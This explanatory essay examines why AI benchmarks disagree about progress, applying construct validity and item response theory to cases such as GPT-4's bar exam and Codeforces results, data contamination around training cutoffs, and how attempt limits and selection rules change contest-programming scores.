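# Why AI benchmarks disagree about progress, and what the disagreements say about what they measure

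## What a benchmark score is evidence for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run new models on many benchmarks and publish the results, which customers, researchers and regulators rely on to judge how fast AI is improving, and at what.

Two benchmarks can both be labelled "reasoning", yet scores on one may climb steeply while scores on the other barely move over the same period. For years the best-known flat score came from competitive programming, in which contestants have limited time to write programs that solve algorithmic problems and pass hidden tests within time and memory limits. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of human test-takers on a simulated bar exam, up from about the 10th for GPT-3.5, but both models rated below the 5th percentile on the contest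 site Codeforces. The pattern has since reversed. In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, according to *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI.

A gap like the one in 2023 could have several causes. The models may have learned one sort of reasoning and not another, the contest problems may have been harder than the exam questions, or the exam questions may have appeared in the training data. Any of these could produce the same pair of scores. Psychologists faced this problem with tests of people, and in the 1950s they set out what evidence is needed to resolve it.

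### From a score to a claim

GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Inferring from this score that GPT-4 can reason mathematically, an ability nobody observes directly, depends on several decisions about the benchmark's design. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon the designers want to measure (for GSM8K, multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task that stands in for it (short answers to word problems), and the metric (an exact match with the correct answer). A poor choice of any of these weakens the inference, even if every item is correct and the scoring has no errors.

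Psychologists call the unobserved ability a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." Here we apply the term to AI models. Construct validity is how far a score supports claims about the construct.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" illustrates this checking with a hypothetical test, X. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is none.) That figure is enough to describe how well X predicts sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. The investigator therefore checks what else X correlates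 with. Suppose X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the others because they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

On this view, validating a test takes a web of expected relations between the construct and other things, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, and no single correlation is enough. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies this idea to language models, arguing that a benchmark supports claims about "reasoning" only once a theory specifies how reasoning relates to neighbouring capabilities and the scores fit those relations. This approach is attractive partly because it leaves open whether a model "really" has a faculty of reasoning.

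Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself. GSM8K scores, for example, can be good evidence about grade-school mathematics but weak evidence about logical reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion about GSM8K.

### How scores go wrong

Messick names two threats to construct validity and holds that both are present in every assessment.

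Construct-irrelevant variance is difference in scores that comes from something other than what the benchmark is meant to measure. It can lower a score, as when a model solves a problem but words the answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its rankings of models with those in HELM, an older public dataset. The rankings correlated .74 on average across ten benchmarks, but .25 on four others, where models wrote free answers and a program looked for an exact match. The likely cause is that HELM's prompts contained worked examples, which show a model how to format its answer, and the paper's prompts did not. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so the two correlations are rough, but the rankings differed even though the items were the same.

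It can also raise scores. Messick's examples are a reading test whose passage some readers already know and a sight-reading test that uses a piece some musicians have practiced. The equivalent for AI is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data. Bean and colleagues point out that contamination includes partial answers and closely related material as well as verbatim copies. They also describe a slower effect that occurs even when nobody trains on test questions. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers keep the techniques that raise its score and drop those that don't, so over the years their methods come to fit the test.

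The other threat, construct under-representation, occurs when a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Many benchmarks borrow problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues note that a model's score on these problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers, where language models have struggled. Even if the problems are excellent, they may cover too little mathematics to support a claim about mathematical ability in general.

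Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on what the score is meant to show. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Similarly, fast recall of standard algorithms is part of being good at competitive programming, but anyone who reads a contest rating as a measure of general reasoning has to treat that recall as a possible source of construct-irrelevant variance.

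### Agreement with other tests and with the world

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. Tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant validity). Two mathematics benchmarks by different designers should rank models in a similar order, and a benchmark of factual recall should rank them somewhat differently. A test can therefore fail because it agrees too closely with a test meant to measure something else.

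They also warned that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that a shared method alone can make scores agree. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, the correlations mostly reflected how the traits were measured. Courtesy and honesty correlated .74 when classmates rated both, but classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test.

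AI benchmarks show the same weakness. Desai and colleagues collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared the model rankings on the rest. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. In a further analysis of three concepts, a shared answer format (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text judged by a language model) predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ item states that Maria and John go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get it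 wrong through prejudice or careless reading.

Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, so reasoning and knowledge may look alike partly because some models are better at nearly everything. Rankings also omit the size of the differences between models. Two benchmarks can put 53 models in almost the same order while a new model gains forty points on one and two points on the other, so high convergent validity across models does not rule out the kind of gap that competitive programming showed.

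Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. An employer, as Cronbach and Meehl put it, does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block-test score may predict something the employer does care about. For a coding benchmark, the outcome might be the share of a model's changes that a software team accepts. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the question for AI as whether a score predicts performance in deployment. But the outside outcome is not automatically the better measure. Early intelligence tests were first accepted because they agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and psychologists later came to trust the tests more than the teachers' opinions.

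### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Correlations treat a benchmark as a single number. Item response theory (IRT) goes down to the items, and gives the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Its two-parameter form is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the probability that a given test-taker answers a given item correctly. The Greek letter θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the level of ability at which a test-taker has an even chance. The remaining number, a, is the item's discrimination: how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. With a = 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and one a unit below succeeds 27% of the time. With a = 3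 those figures become 95% and 5%, and the item separates the two far better.

θ, a and b are not known in advance, so a statistician estimates them together from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) did this for 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as correct. It found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold among the items in each benchmark.

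Under this formula, two benchmarks can appear to disagree about progress even when they measure the same ability. For example, both might use items of discrimination 1, with every item at difficulty 1 on the easier benchmark and difficulty 6 on the harder one. If a developer's new model improves from θ = 0 to θ = 2, its expected score rises from 27% to 73% on the easier benchmark but only from 0.2% to 1.8% on the harder one, which most readers would call flat. If later models improve from θ = 5 to θ = 7, the expected score rises from 27% to 73% on the harder benchmark but only from 98.2% to 99.8% on the easier one. Ability grew by two units both times, but the first gain showed up mainly on the easier benchmark and the second mainly on the harder one.

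An item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the test-taker's ability. Its information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the test-taker's chance of success and a is how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. For a given item, this is about thirteen times larger when P is 50% than when it is 98%. Items that every model passes, or every model fails, therefore give almost no evidence about which model is better. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when its top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. A benchmark that is far too hard for current models also fails to separate them.

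All of this assumes a single θ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a similar S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks, makes the same assumption but concedes that it is false. How badly it fails depends on the tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the abilities estimated on each of their eight benchmarks and found that one underlying dimension accounted for 47% of the variance and three for 77%, so a single number leaves out much of the variation in safety behaviour.

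### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues examined how much evidence of construct validity AI benchmark designers provide. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini screened out those that did not meet the inclusion criteria, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. The reviewers then answered the same 21 questions about each article, including how it defined what it measured, where the items came from, how it scored answers, and what it claimed.

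Of the 445 articles, 53.4% presented at least some evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it measured, where even an argument that the tasks resembled real work counted as evidence. Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon, but reviewers judged nearly half of the definitions to be contested. Just over a third (35.2%) compared their results with those of other benchmarks of similar phenomena, a comparison needed to assess convergent validity. Only 23 articles tested criterion validity by comparing benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, though reviewers considered another 119 benchmarks realistic in themselves.

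Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The omission matters most for small benchmarks. A model that gets 70 of 100 items right has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a model that gets 74 right may be no better. Some disagreements between benchmarks will therefore be just noise.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to address these gaps. Designers should define the phenomenon, including what it leaves out, and measure only that, for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format. They should choose items that represent the whole range of the task, not just convenient ones, and report the weaknesses of any older dataset or human exam they reuse. They should check for contamination from the start, keep some items private, and attach uncertainty estimates to scores. Bean and colleagues also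 advise them to study the errors models make and to argue explicitly that the task measures the intended construct. The checklist reveals omissions in GSM8K, whose creators kept no items private and did no error analysis. Models later did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, which Bean and colleagues take as a probable sign of contamination.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The coding of the other articles relies mainly on one reader. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some that developers quote often. An omission in an article doesn't make the benchmark bad, but it means someone who finds that two benchmarks disagree will usually have to look for the cause without much help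 from the people who built them.

### Four explanations for a gap

Cronbach and Meehl noted that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the correlation alone cannot show whether the problem is in one test, the other, or the construct itself. For AI benchmarks, there are four possible explanations, which the following cases test.

Scores may be rising on one test and flat on the other because the tests measure the same ability at different difficulties, and models are not yet good enough to gain on the harder one. If so, scores on the harder test should start to rise once models improve enough, and items of equal difficulty from both tests should show similar gains.

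Leaks, answer format or scoring may distort one of the scores. Evaluators can test for this by changing the suspected cause and keeping everything else the same. They can write new items of the same kind, ask the same questions in another format, or allow one submission instead of many. If a gain disappears after such a change, it was not evidence about the construct.

Developers may have trained for one test more than for the other. Unlike a leak, this can still produce an accurate score, because a model that has practised thousands of contest problems may really be better at them. But the score does not support a claim about reasoning in general. The gap between scores on the two tests should vary between developers, depending on what each trained on.

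Another possible explanation is that the abilities are distinct, and "reasoning" was too broad a name for both. Ruling out the other explanations isn't enough to show this. Several tests of each supposed ability, in different formats, must also agree more with each other than with tests of the other ability. This explanation is also hard to separate from uneven training. If practice on contest problems raises contest scores and nothing else, training produced the gap, but the failure of the practice to carry over is also a reason to think that there are two abilities.

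## GPT-4 in 2023: high exam scores and a flat contest rating

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it published 34 results on tests designed for people, alongside those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The bar exam result got most of the attention. The table below lists it with a dozen others, including the percentile among human test-takers where OpenAI gave one.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
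|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 147 of 170 (about 25th) | 163 of 170 (about 80th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high school) | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
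| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 24 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12 (for older pupils) | 30 of 150 (4th–8th) | 60 of 150 (45th–66th) |
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

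GPT-4 did improve on another programming test. On LeetCode, a website where many programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 76% of the easy problems, while GPT-3.5 solved 29%. Some tests outside programming also showed no clear gain. Scores on GRE Writing and two AP English exams did not change, and the AMC 10 score fell by only six points, the value of one correct answer.

OpenAI estimated the Codeforces ratings by simulation, giving each model 10 recent contests of roughly six problems, with 10 attempts at each problem. After each contest it adjusted the model's Elo rating, which rises when a contestant does better than expected from the opponents' ratings and falls when the contestant does worse. It repeated the adjustment until the rating settled, as if the model had entered the same contest repeatedly with the same result. OpenAI simulated each contest 100 times and averaged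 the ratings.

The model solved no problems in about half of the simulations, which gives a rating of 0. The highest rating from any single contest was around 1000 for GPT-3.5 and 1300 for GPT-4. OpenAI does not report how many of the zeros belong to each model, but if half of each model's simulations ended at zero, the other half averaged about 520 for GPT-3.5 and 780 for GPT-4.

### One ability at two levels of difficulty

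The zeros suggest that the contests were too hard to show much of GPT-4's improvement. Item response theory gives an idea of how large such an effect can be. Suppose that tests A and B measure the same ability and that every item on both has a discrimination of 2. Test A's items have difficulty 0.5 and test B's have difficulty 3.

| Ability | Expected score on A | Expected score on B |
|---|---|---|
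| 0 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 95% | 12% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% |

As with the two benchmarks in the previous section, a single ability makes A and B diverge and then reverses the pattern. B hardly moves from 0 to 1 because its scores are still near zero (a floor effect), and A hardly moves from 2 to 3 because its scores are already close to the maximum (a ceiling effect).

The difficulty explanation also predicts how the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, change with ability. In the formula, raising ability by one unit multiplies the odds by the same factor on all items of equal discrimination, regardless of their difficulty. With a discrimination of 2, the factor is about 7.4. As ability rises from 0 to 1, the odds rise from 0.37 to 2.7 on test A and from 0.0025 to 0.018 on test B. The odds grow by the same factor on both tests, even though the gains in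 percentage points are very different.

LeetCode sorts its problems by difficulty, which allows a rough check. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the share of problems solved rose by 46 percentage points on easy problems, 16 on medium and 7 on hard. The odds of solving a problem rose by a factor of 7.5 on easy problems and 3.2 on medium ones. GPT-3.5 solved no hard problems, so the factor there can't be calculated exactly. The usual correction, adding half a problem to every count, gives 7.5 with a very wide margin of error. The other two factors are also imprecise, with 95% ranges of about 3 to 20 for easy problems and about 1.3 to 8 for medium ones. These ranges are consistent with a common factor, but also with quite different ones.

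From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the odds of a right answer rose by a factor of 2.3 on the chemistry olympiad, 2.7 on a medical knowledge test and 3.9 on the theory part of an advanced sommelier exam. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions lower these factors, but correcting for a one-in-four chance of guessing right raises the chemistry factor only to 3.5. GPT-4's programming contest rating was 132 Elo points higher than GPT-3.5's, which in the standard formula multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by 2.1. This comparison is loose because the contest ratings are averages that mix real ratings with zeros. Still, much of the contrast between the exam and programming results comes from the scales on which OpenAI reported them.

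OpenAI had the same difficulty forecasting GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Pass rates close to zero are nearly impossible to estimate, so OpenAI left the 15 hardest tasks out of the forecast.

If difficulty caused the gap, contest scores should have climbed once models became good enough, and they did. By December 2024 OpenAI was reporting a Codeforces performance rating of 2727 for its model o3, though raoxj (2024) found this figure hard to interpret in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* because OpenAI had published so little about how it was calculated. The rise fits the difficulty explanation but doesn't confirm it, because starting to train models for contests would have produced the same rise.

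The worked example also assumes that the bar exam and Codeforces draw on the same ability, which a critic would dispute. Scores from two models are not enough to test this assumption, because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each test, difficulty and discrimination. With only two scores per test, some choice of those numbers will reproduce any pair of gains.

### Problems from before and after the training cutoff

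Contamination could produce a similar gap if GPT-4 had seen the exam questions in training but not the contest problems. Suspicion began with the contest problems in March 2023, when the software engineer Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved all ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 that he tried, but none of ten recent ones. If age made no difference, the chance that all ten solved problems would be the older ones is 1 in 184,756. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) tested this observation on thousands of problems.

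Roberts and colleagues treated the training cutoff as a natural experiment. The training data of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ended in September 2021, apart from small later additions, so it could have included older problems but probably not newer ones. The researchers gave the models 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, took one program per problem, and recorded the share of test cases each program passed. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub code, as a rough guide to how many copies the training data might contain. A model that relies on memory should do better on widely copied problems than on obscure ones of the same difficulty, but only for problems from before the cutoff.

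GPT-4 showed this pattern. With difficulty held constant, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5% on the older problems. The effect was 0.0% on the newer ones (95% range −1.4% to +1.4%). For GPT-3.5, the figures were 2.5% and 1.4%, and their ranges overlap, so only GPT-4's change is clear. The effect per unit is small, but this count is a crude measure of exposure and cannot capture everything a model remembers.

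The results on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles, were starker. Solvers normally write a program to find the answer, usually a single number, but Roberts and colleagues asked the models for the number alone. On 765 puzzles from before the cutoff, each unit of GitHub presence raised GPT-4's odds of success by 48%. Neither model solved any of the 72 later puzzles.

#### Were the newer problems harder?

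Harder problems do not seem to explain the drop after the cutoff. In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, a later version of the same paper, Roberts and colleagues compared the mix of difficulty ratings on both sites, and of topics on Codeforces, before and after September 2021, and found no statistically significant change. Other evaluators found that GPT-4's success rate on Codeforces fell steeply after that date at every level of difficulty and for every type of problem. A shift towards harder problems would not cause a drop within each level.

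But those ratings reflect how hard a problem is for people, and newer problems could be harder for language models at the same human rating. The newer problems did have longer inputs, with the median growing from 18 characters to 38 in the public test cases and from 21 to 27 in the private ones. Roberts and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a hidden cause of this kind.

Comparing models with different cutoffs can help address the objection. If the problems changed in late 2021, every model should do worse on problems published after that, whereas contamination would make each model do worse on problems published after its own cutoff. Roberts and colleagues tested Google's Code Bison, whose cutoff they took to be February 2023. GitHub presence improved its results on problems from before that date and had no detectable effect on later ones, but they had only four months of later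 problems, too few for a firm conclusion.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) provides better evidence from GPT-4o, a later model with a later cutoff. It divides programming tasks into six periods by release date and compares GPT-4o's pass rates in four programming languages. The pass rate fell from 52.0% on tasks from before the cutoff to 32.8% on later ones in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. It stayed low and about the same in OCaml and Haskell, which have far less code online. Harder tasks should have lowered the scores in all four languages, so the drops in only Java and Scala look like contamination. But floor effects weaken this comparison too. A rise in difficulty that lowered Java's rate from 52% to 33% would lower a 10% rate only to about 5%, which is easy to mistake for stability.

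#### What leaks could have done to the 2023 scores

Contamination can hardly explain the low contest rating, because OpenAI used recent contests, which GPT-4 had mostly not seen. It could explain the gap only if it had raised the exam scores, and raised GPT-4's more than GPT-3.5's. That is conceivable, since the two models shared a training-data cutoff and GPT-4's results depended more than GPT-3.5's did on how widely a problem had circulated.

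*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, raised the possibility that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on its training data. OpenAI had checked for this by searching the training data for three random 50-character fragments of each question, then rescoring the exams without the questions that matched. It found matches for 39% of the LSAT questions, but without them GPT-4's estimated score rose from 163 to 169. Across the exams, removing matched questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them.

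OpenAI acknowledges that its search can miss a copied question if a few words have been changed, so a reworded LSAT question could have counted as clean. The evidence for the bar exam is better. OpenAI found no matches, and ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* identifies the exam as that of July 2022, ten months after the cutoff. Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to explain the best-known gain in the table, though they may have contributed to others.

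### Percentiles and the people behind them

GPT-4's percentiles on the bar exam (90th) and Codeforces (below the 5th) compare it with different groups of people. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to identify the bar exam group. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The closest match was an unofficial conversion of scores to percentiles from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time.

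With GPT-4's score fixed at 298, Martínez worked out where it would fall in other groups.

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 overall | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4, essays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd | about 90th | 69th |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 0 | 45th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal curve, took the mean from published averages, and inferred the spread from New York pass rates. The abstract gives the 48th percentile for the last group, not the 45th. The researchers who ran the original bar exam test reject the conclusion that the 90th percentile was too high, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

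The score is also less reliable than it looks. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% correct against the original 75.7%. But accuracy fell to 70.9% when the prompt simply asked the model to answer the question, and rose to 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. The scores on the essays, which make up half of the exam, are even less reliable, because the graders used no official rubric and did not grade blind at first.

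These corrections lower GPT-4's standing a good deal, but even when compared only with people who passed, the most demanding group, it still moved from the bottom to near the middle. The choice of comparison group therefore exaggerated the contrast with Codeforces, but some contrast remains after the corrections.

A contest rating is less exposed to this problem because it accounts for the strength of the opposition. If a thousand beginners joined Codeforces, GPT-4's percentile would rise, but a rating of 392 would still predict roughly the same results against any given opponent. The "below 5th" percentile does depend on who competes, since it ranks GPT-4 among people who choose to enter programming contests. Students are an easier comparison group. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports that GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points on a university algorithms exam, about the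 average student's mark, and that GPT-3.5 had earned 20.5. The grader knew which answers came from GPT-4, so the 3.5-point gain is uncertain.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to all such comparisons, arguing that exams designed for people are meaningless for language models. Martínez gives a reason to take the objection seriously. People take the bar exam without books, but GPT-4 has absorbed so much text that for it the exam is in effect open-book. A lawyer and a model may therefore reach the same score in different ways, and comparing the model with a different group of people doesn't correct for that. The objection applies less to the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which compares two language models.

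### Training and separate abilities

OpenAI says it did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams, but it did add practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to the training data. This preparation partly explains why GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, up from 57.1% for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI advises readers to keep it in mind when interpreting the score. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing else about the data, so outsiders cannot tell how much contest code either model learned from, or whether the amount changed between them. Uneven training should also produce gaps between benchmarks that differ from one developer to another, but this case covers only OpenAI.

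The results also don't show whether contest programming is a separate ability, because two models are too few to calculate whether contest scores correlate more closely with each other than with exam scores. Writing is a better candidate for a separate ability in the table. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 4 out of 6 on GRE Writing, in the middle of the scale, so a floor effect could not have hidden an improvement. The scale is coarse, though, and a small gain might not have changed the score. But the bar exam essays seemed to improve enormously between the two models, and Martínez gives GPT-4's weaker results on other writing exams as one reason its bar exam result was so startling.

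The evidence counts against leaks as an explanation for the flat contest rating, because the contests were recent. It also counts against the choice of comparison group, because the bar exam gain holds whichever group is used. There was certainly a floor effect, because half of the simulations ended at zero. Two models from one developer are not enough to determine whether that effect explains the whole gap, or whether training or a distinct ability also held GPT-4 back.

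## Contest programming from 2025 to 2026: how the scoring changes the result

By 2025 leading models could solve enough contest problems for their results to show differences between them. In February OpenAI estimated that its model o3 would rank among the top 200 active contestants on Codeforces. In June a team that included olympiad medalists reported that the best model it tested had solved none of the hardest problems in a new benchmark drawn largely from Codeforces. Much of this disagreement came from how each group turned the models' programs into a score.

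### Scoring rules and ratings

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives a team of three students one computer and five hours for 10 to 13 problems. A program that fails even one hidden test earns no credit. The team that solves the most problems wins, and time breaks ties.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils, sets six problems over two days and divides each into subtasks, which are easier versions with smaller inputs or extra restrictions. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask, so someone who never finds a full solution can still score well. What counts as a "gold-medal level" result also depends on the contest. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper about an NVIDIA model, notes that the IOI gives gold to about one contestant in twelve and the ICPC World Finals only to the top four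 teams.

Ratings make results comparable across contests. Codeforces puts contestants and problems on the same scale, so that a contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000. For a contestant rated r and a problem rated d, the Elo formula gives the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

If the rating r is 2116 and the problem's difficulty d is 2500, the exponent is 0.96 and the chance of solving the problem is about 10%. Adding 400 points to the rating multiplies the odds by ten. This is the item response formula again, with the rating as ability and the same discrimination for every problem.

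The choice of score can change which model looks better. Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LiveOIBench*, tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 olympiad contests. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fully solved 47.8% of the problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 44.5%. But Gemini earned slightly more of the available points, presumably through partial credit on subtasks. It also finished ahead of 72% of human contestants on average, compared with 60% for GPT-OSS-120B.

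### Two reports from 2025

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models trained to reason at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. OpenAI simulated 12 Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o, which lacks this training, rated 808. The first reasoning model, o1, reached 1673, and o3 reached 2724, above 99.8% of contestants. On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 scored 396 points out of 600, above the gold threshold of about 360.

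*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether results like these showed reasoning at the level of the best human contestants. The team collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and related contests while each contest was running, before any solutions appeared online. Medalists labelled each problem by the techniques it requires and by whether success depends mainly on knowing standard methods, on careful derivation, or on spotting something that makes the problem easy. Problems rated up to 2000 counted as easy, those above 3000 as hard, and the rest as medium. Each model wrote one C++ program per problem and could not run it before submitting. The percentages are therefore pass@1 scores, the share of problems solved with one sampled answer.

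| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

All the easy and medium percentages are multiples of 1/71, so each tier probably has 71 problems. If so, the 53.5% has a standard error of about six percentage points.

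The medalists then examined 125 rejected submissions from o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings. The model's submissions contained 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in its implementation than the people's did. Most models also rated below 1500 on topics such as game theory, where a solution usually depends on a new observation, and did much better where they could combine well-known templates. Zheng and colleagues concluded that high scores seemed to come largely from "implementation precision and tool augmentation, not superior reasoning", and that models were still significantly behind the best human contestants.

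*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), from the same month, rated two of the same models much more highly. It compared their scores with the medal thresholds of past contests and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high could win silver at the IOI and gold at the ICPC World Finals. Both papers' results can be true because a contestant can win a medal without solving the hardest problem. Problems from past contests are also more likely to have been in the models' training data than problems collected live.

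The zero on hard problems was predictable from the rating alone. The Elo formula gives a contestant rated 2116 a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and a lower chance on anything harder. The 53.5% on medium problems seems high for a rating of 2116, but even a contestant rated 2400 would solve only about 3% of problems rated 3000. The zeros are therefore a floor effect, like the one in GPT-4's simulated contests.

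### Attempts, selection and tools

Evaluators run a model inside a harness, which is the set of tools, prompts, number of attempts and selection rules they give it. OpenAI's results on the 2024 IOI show how much the harness can matter. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming, in the contest and later tested o3 on the same problems.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
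|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Clustering and ranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | Samples with the most computation | 396 |

For each subtask, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs. OpenAI's software grouped those that gave identical outputs on test inputs the model had invented, then ranked the groups, partly with a learned scoring function. The system scored 213 points, which placed it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the same model passed the gold threshold. It could already write enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure could not reliably find them. Under the looser limit, the official judge identified them instead.

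o3's Codeforces rating also relied on selection. OpenAI sampled 1,162 programs for each problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and counted the problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed. Its paper lists how many of the 1,162 programs passed on each problem. The table below uses those counts and the LiveCodeBench Pro tiers to show what o3 would have scored with fewer attempts on the 59 problems rated above 2000.

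| Tier | One random program | Ten random programs | Ten chosen from 1,162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (37 problems) | 33% | 58% | 81% |
| Hard (22 problems) | 1.3% | 8% | 14% |

With one attempt, o3 would have solved 33% of the medium problems and almost none of the hard ones. Its medium score would have been lower than the 53.5% that Zheng and colleagues reported for o4-mini-high. The comparison is rough because the problems and models differ and o3 could run its code, but most of the apparent contradiction between the two reports disappears when both count single attempts.

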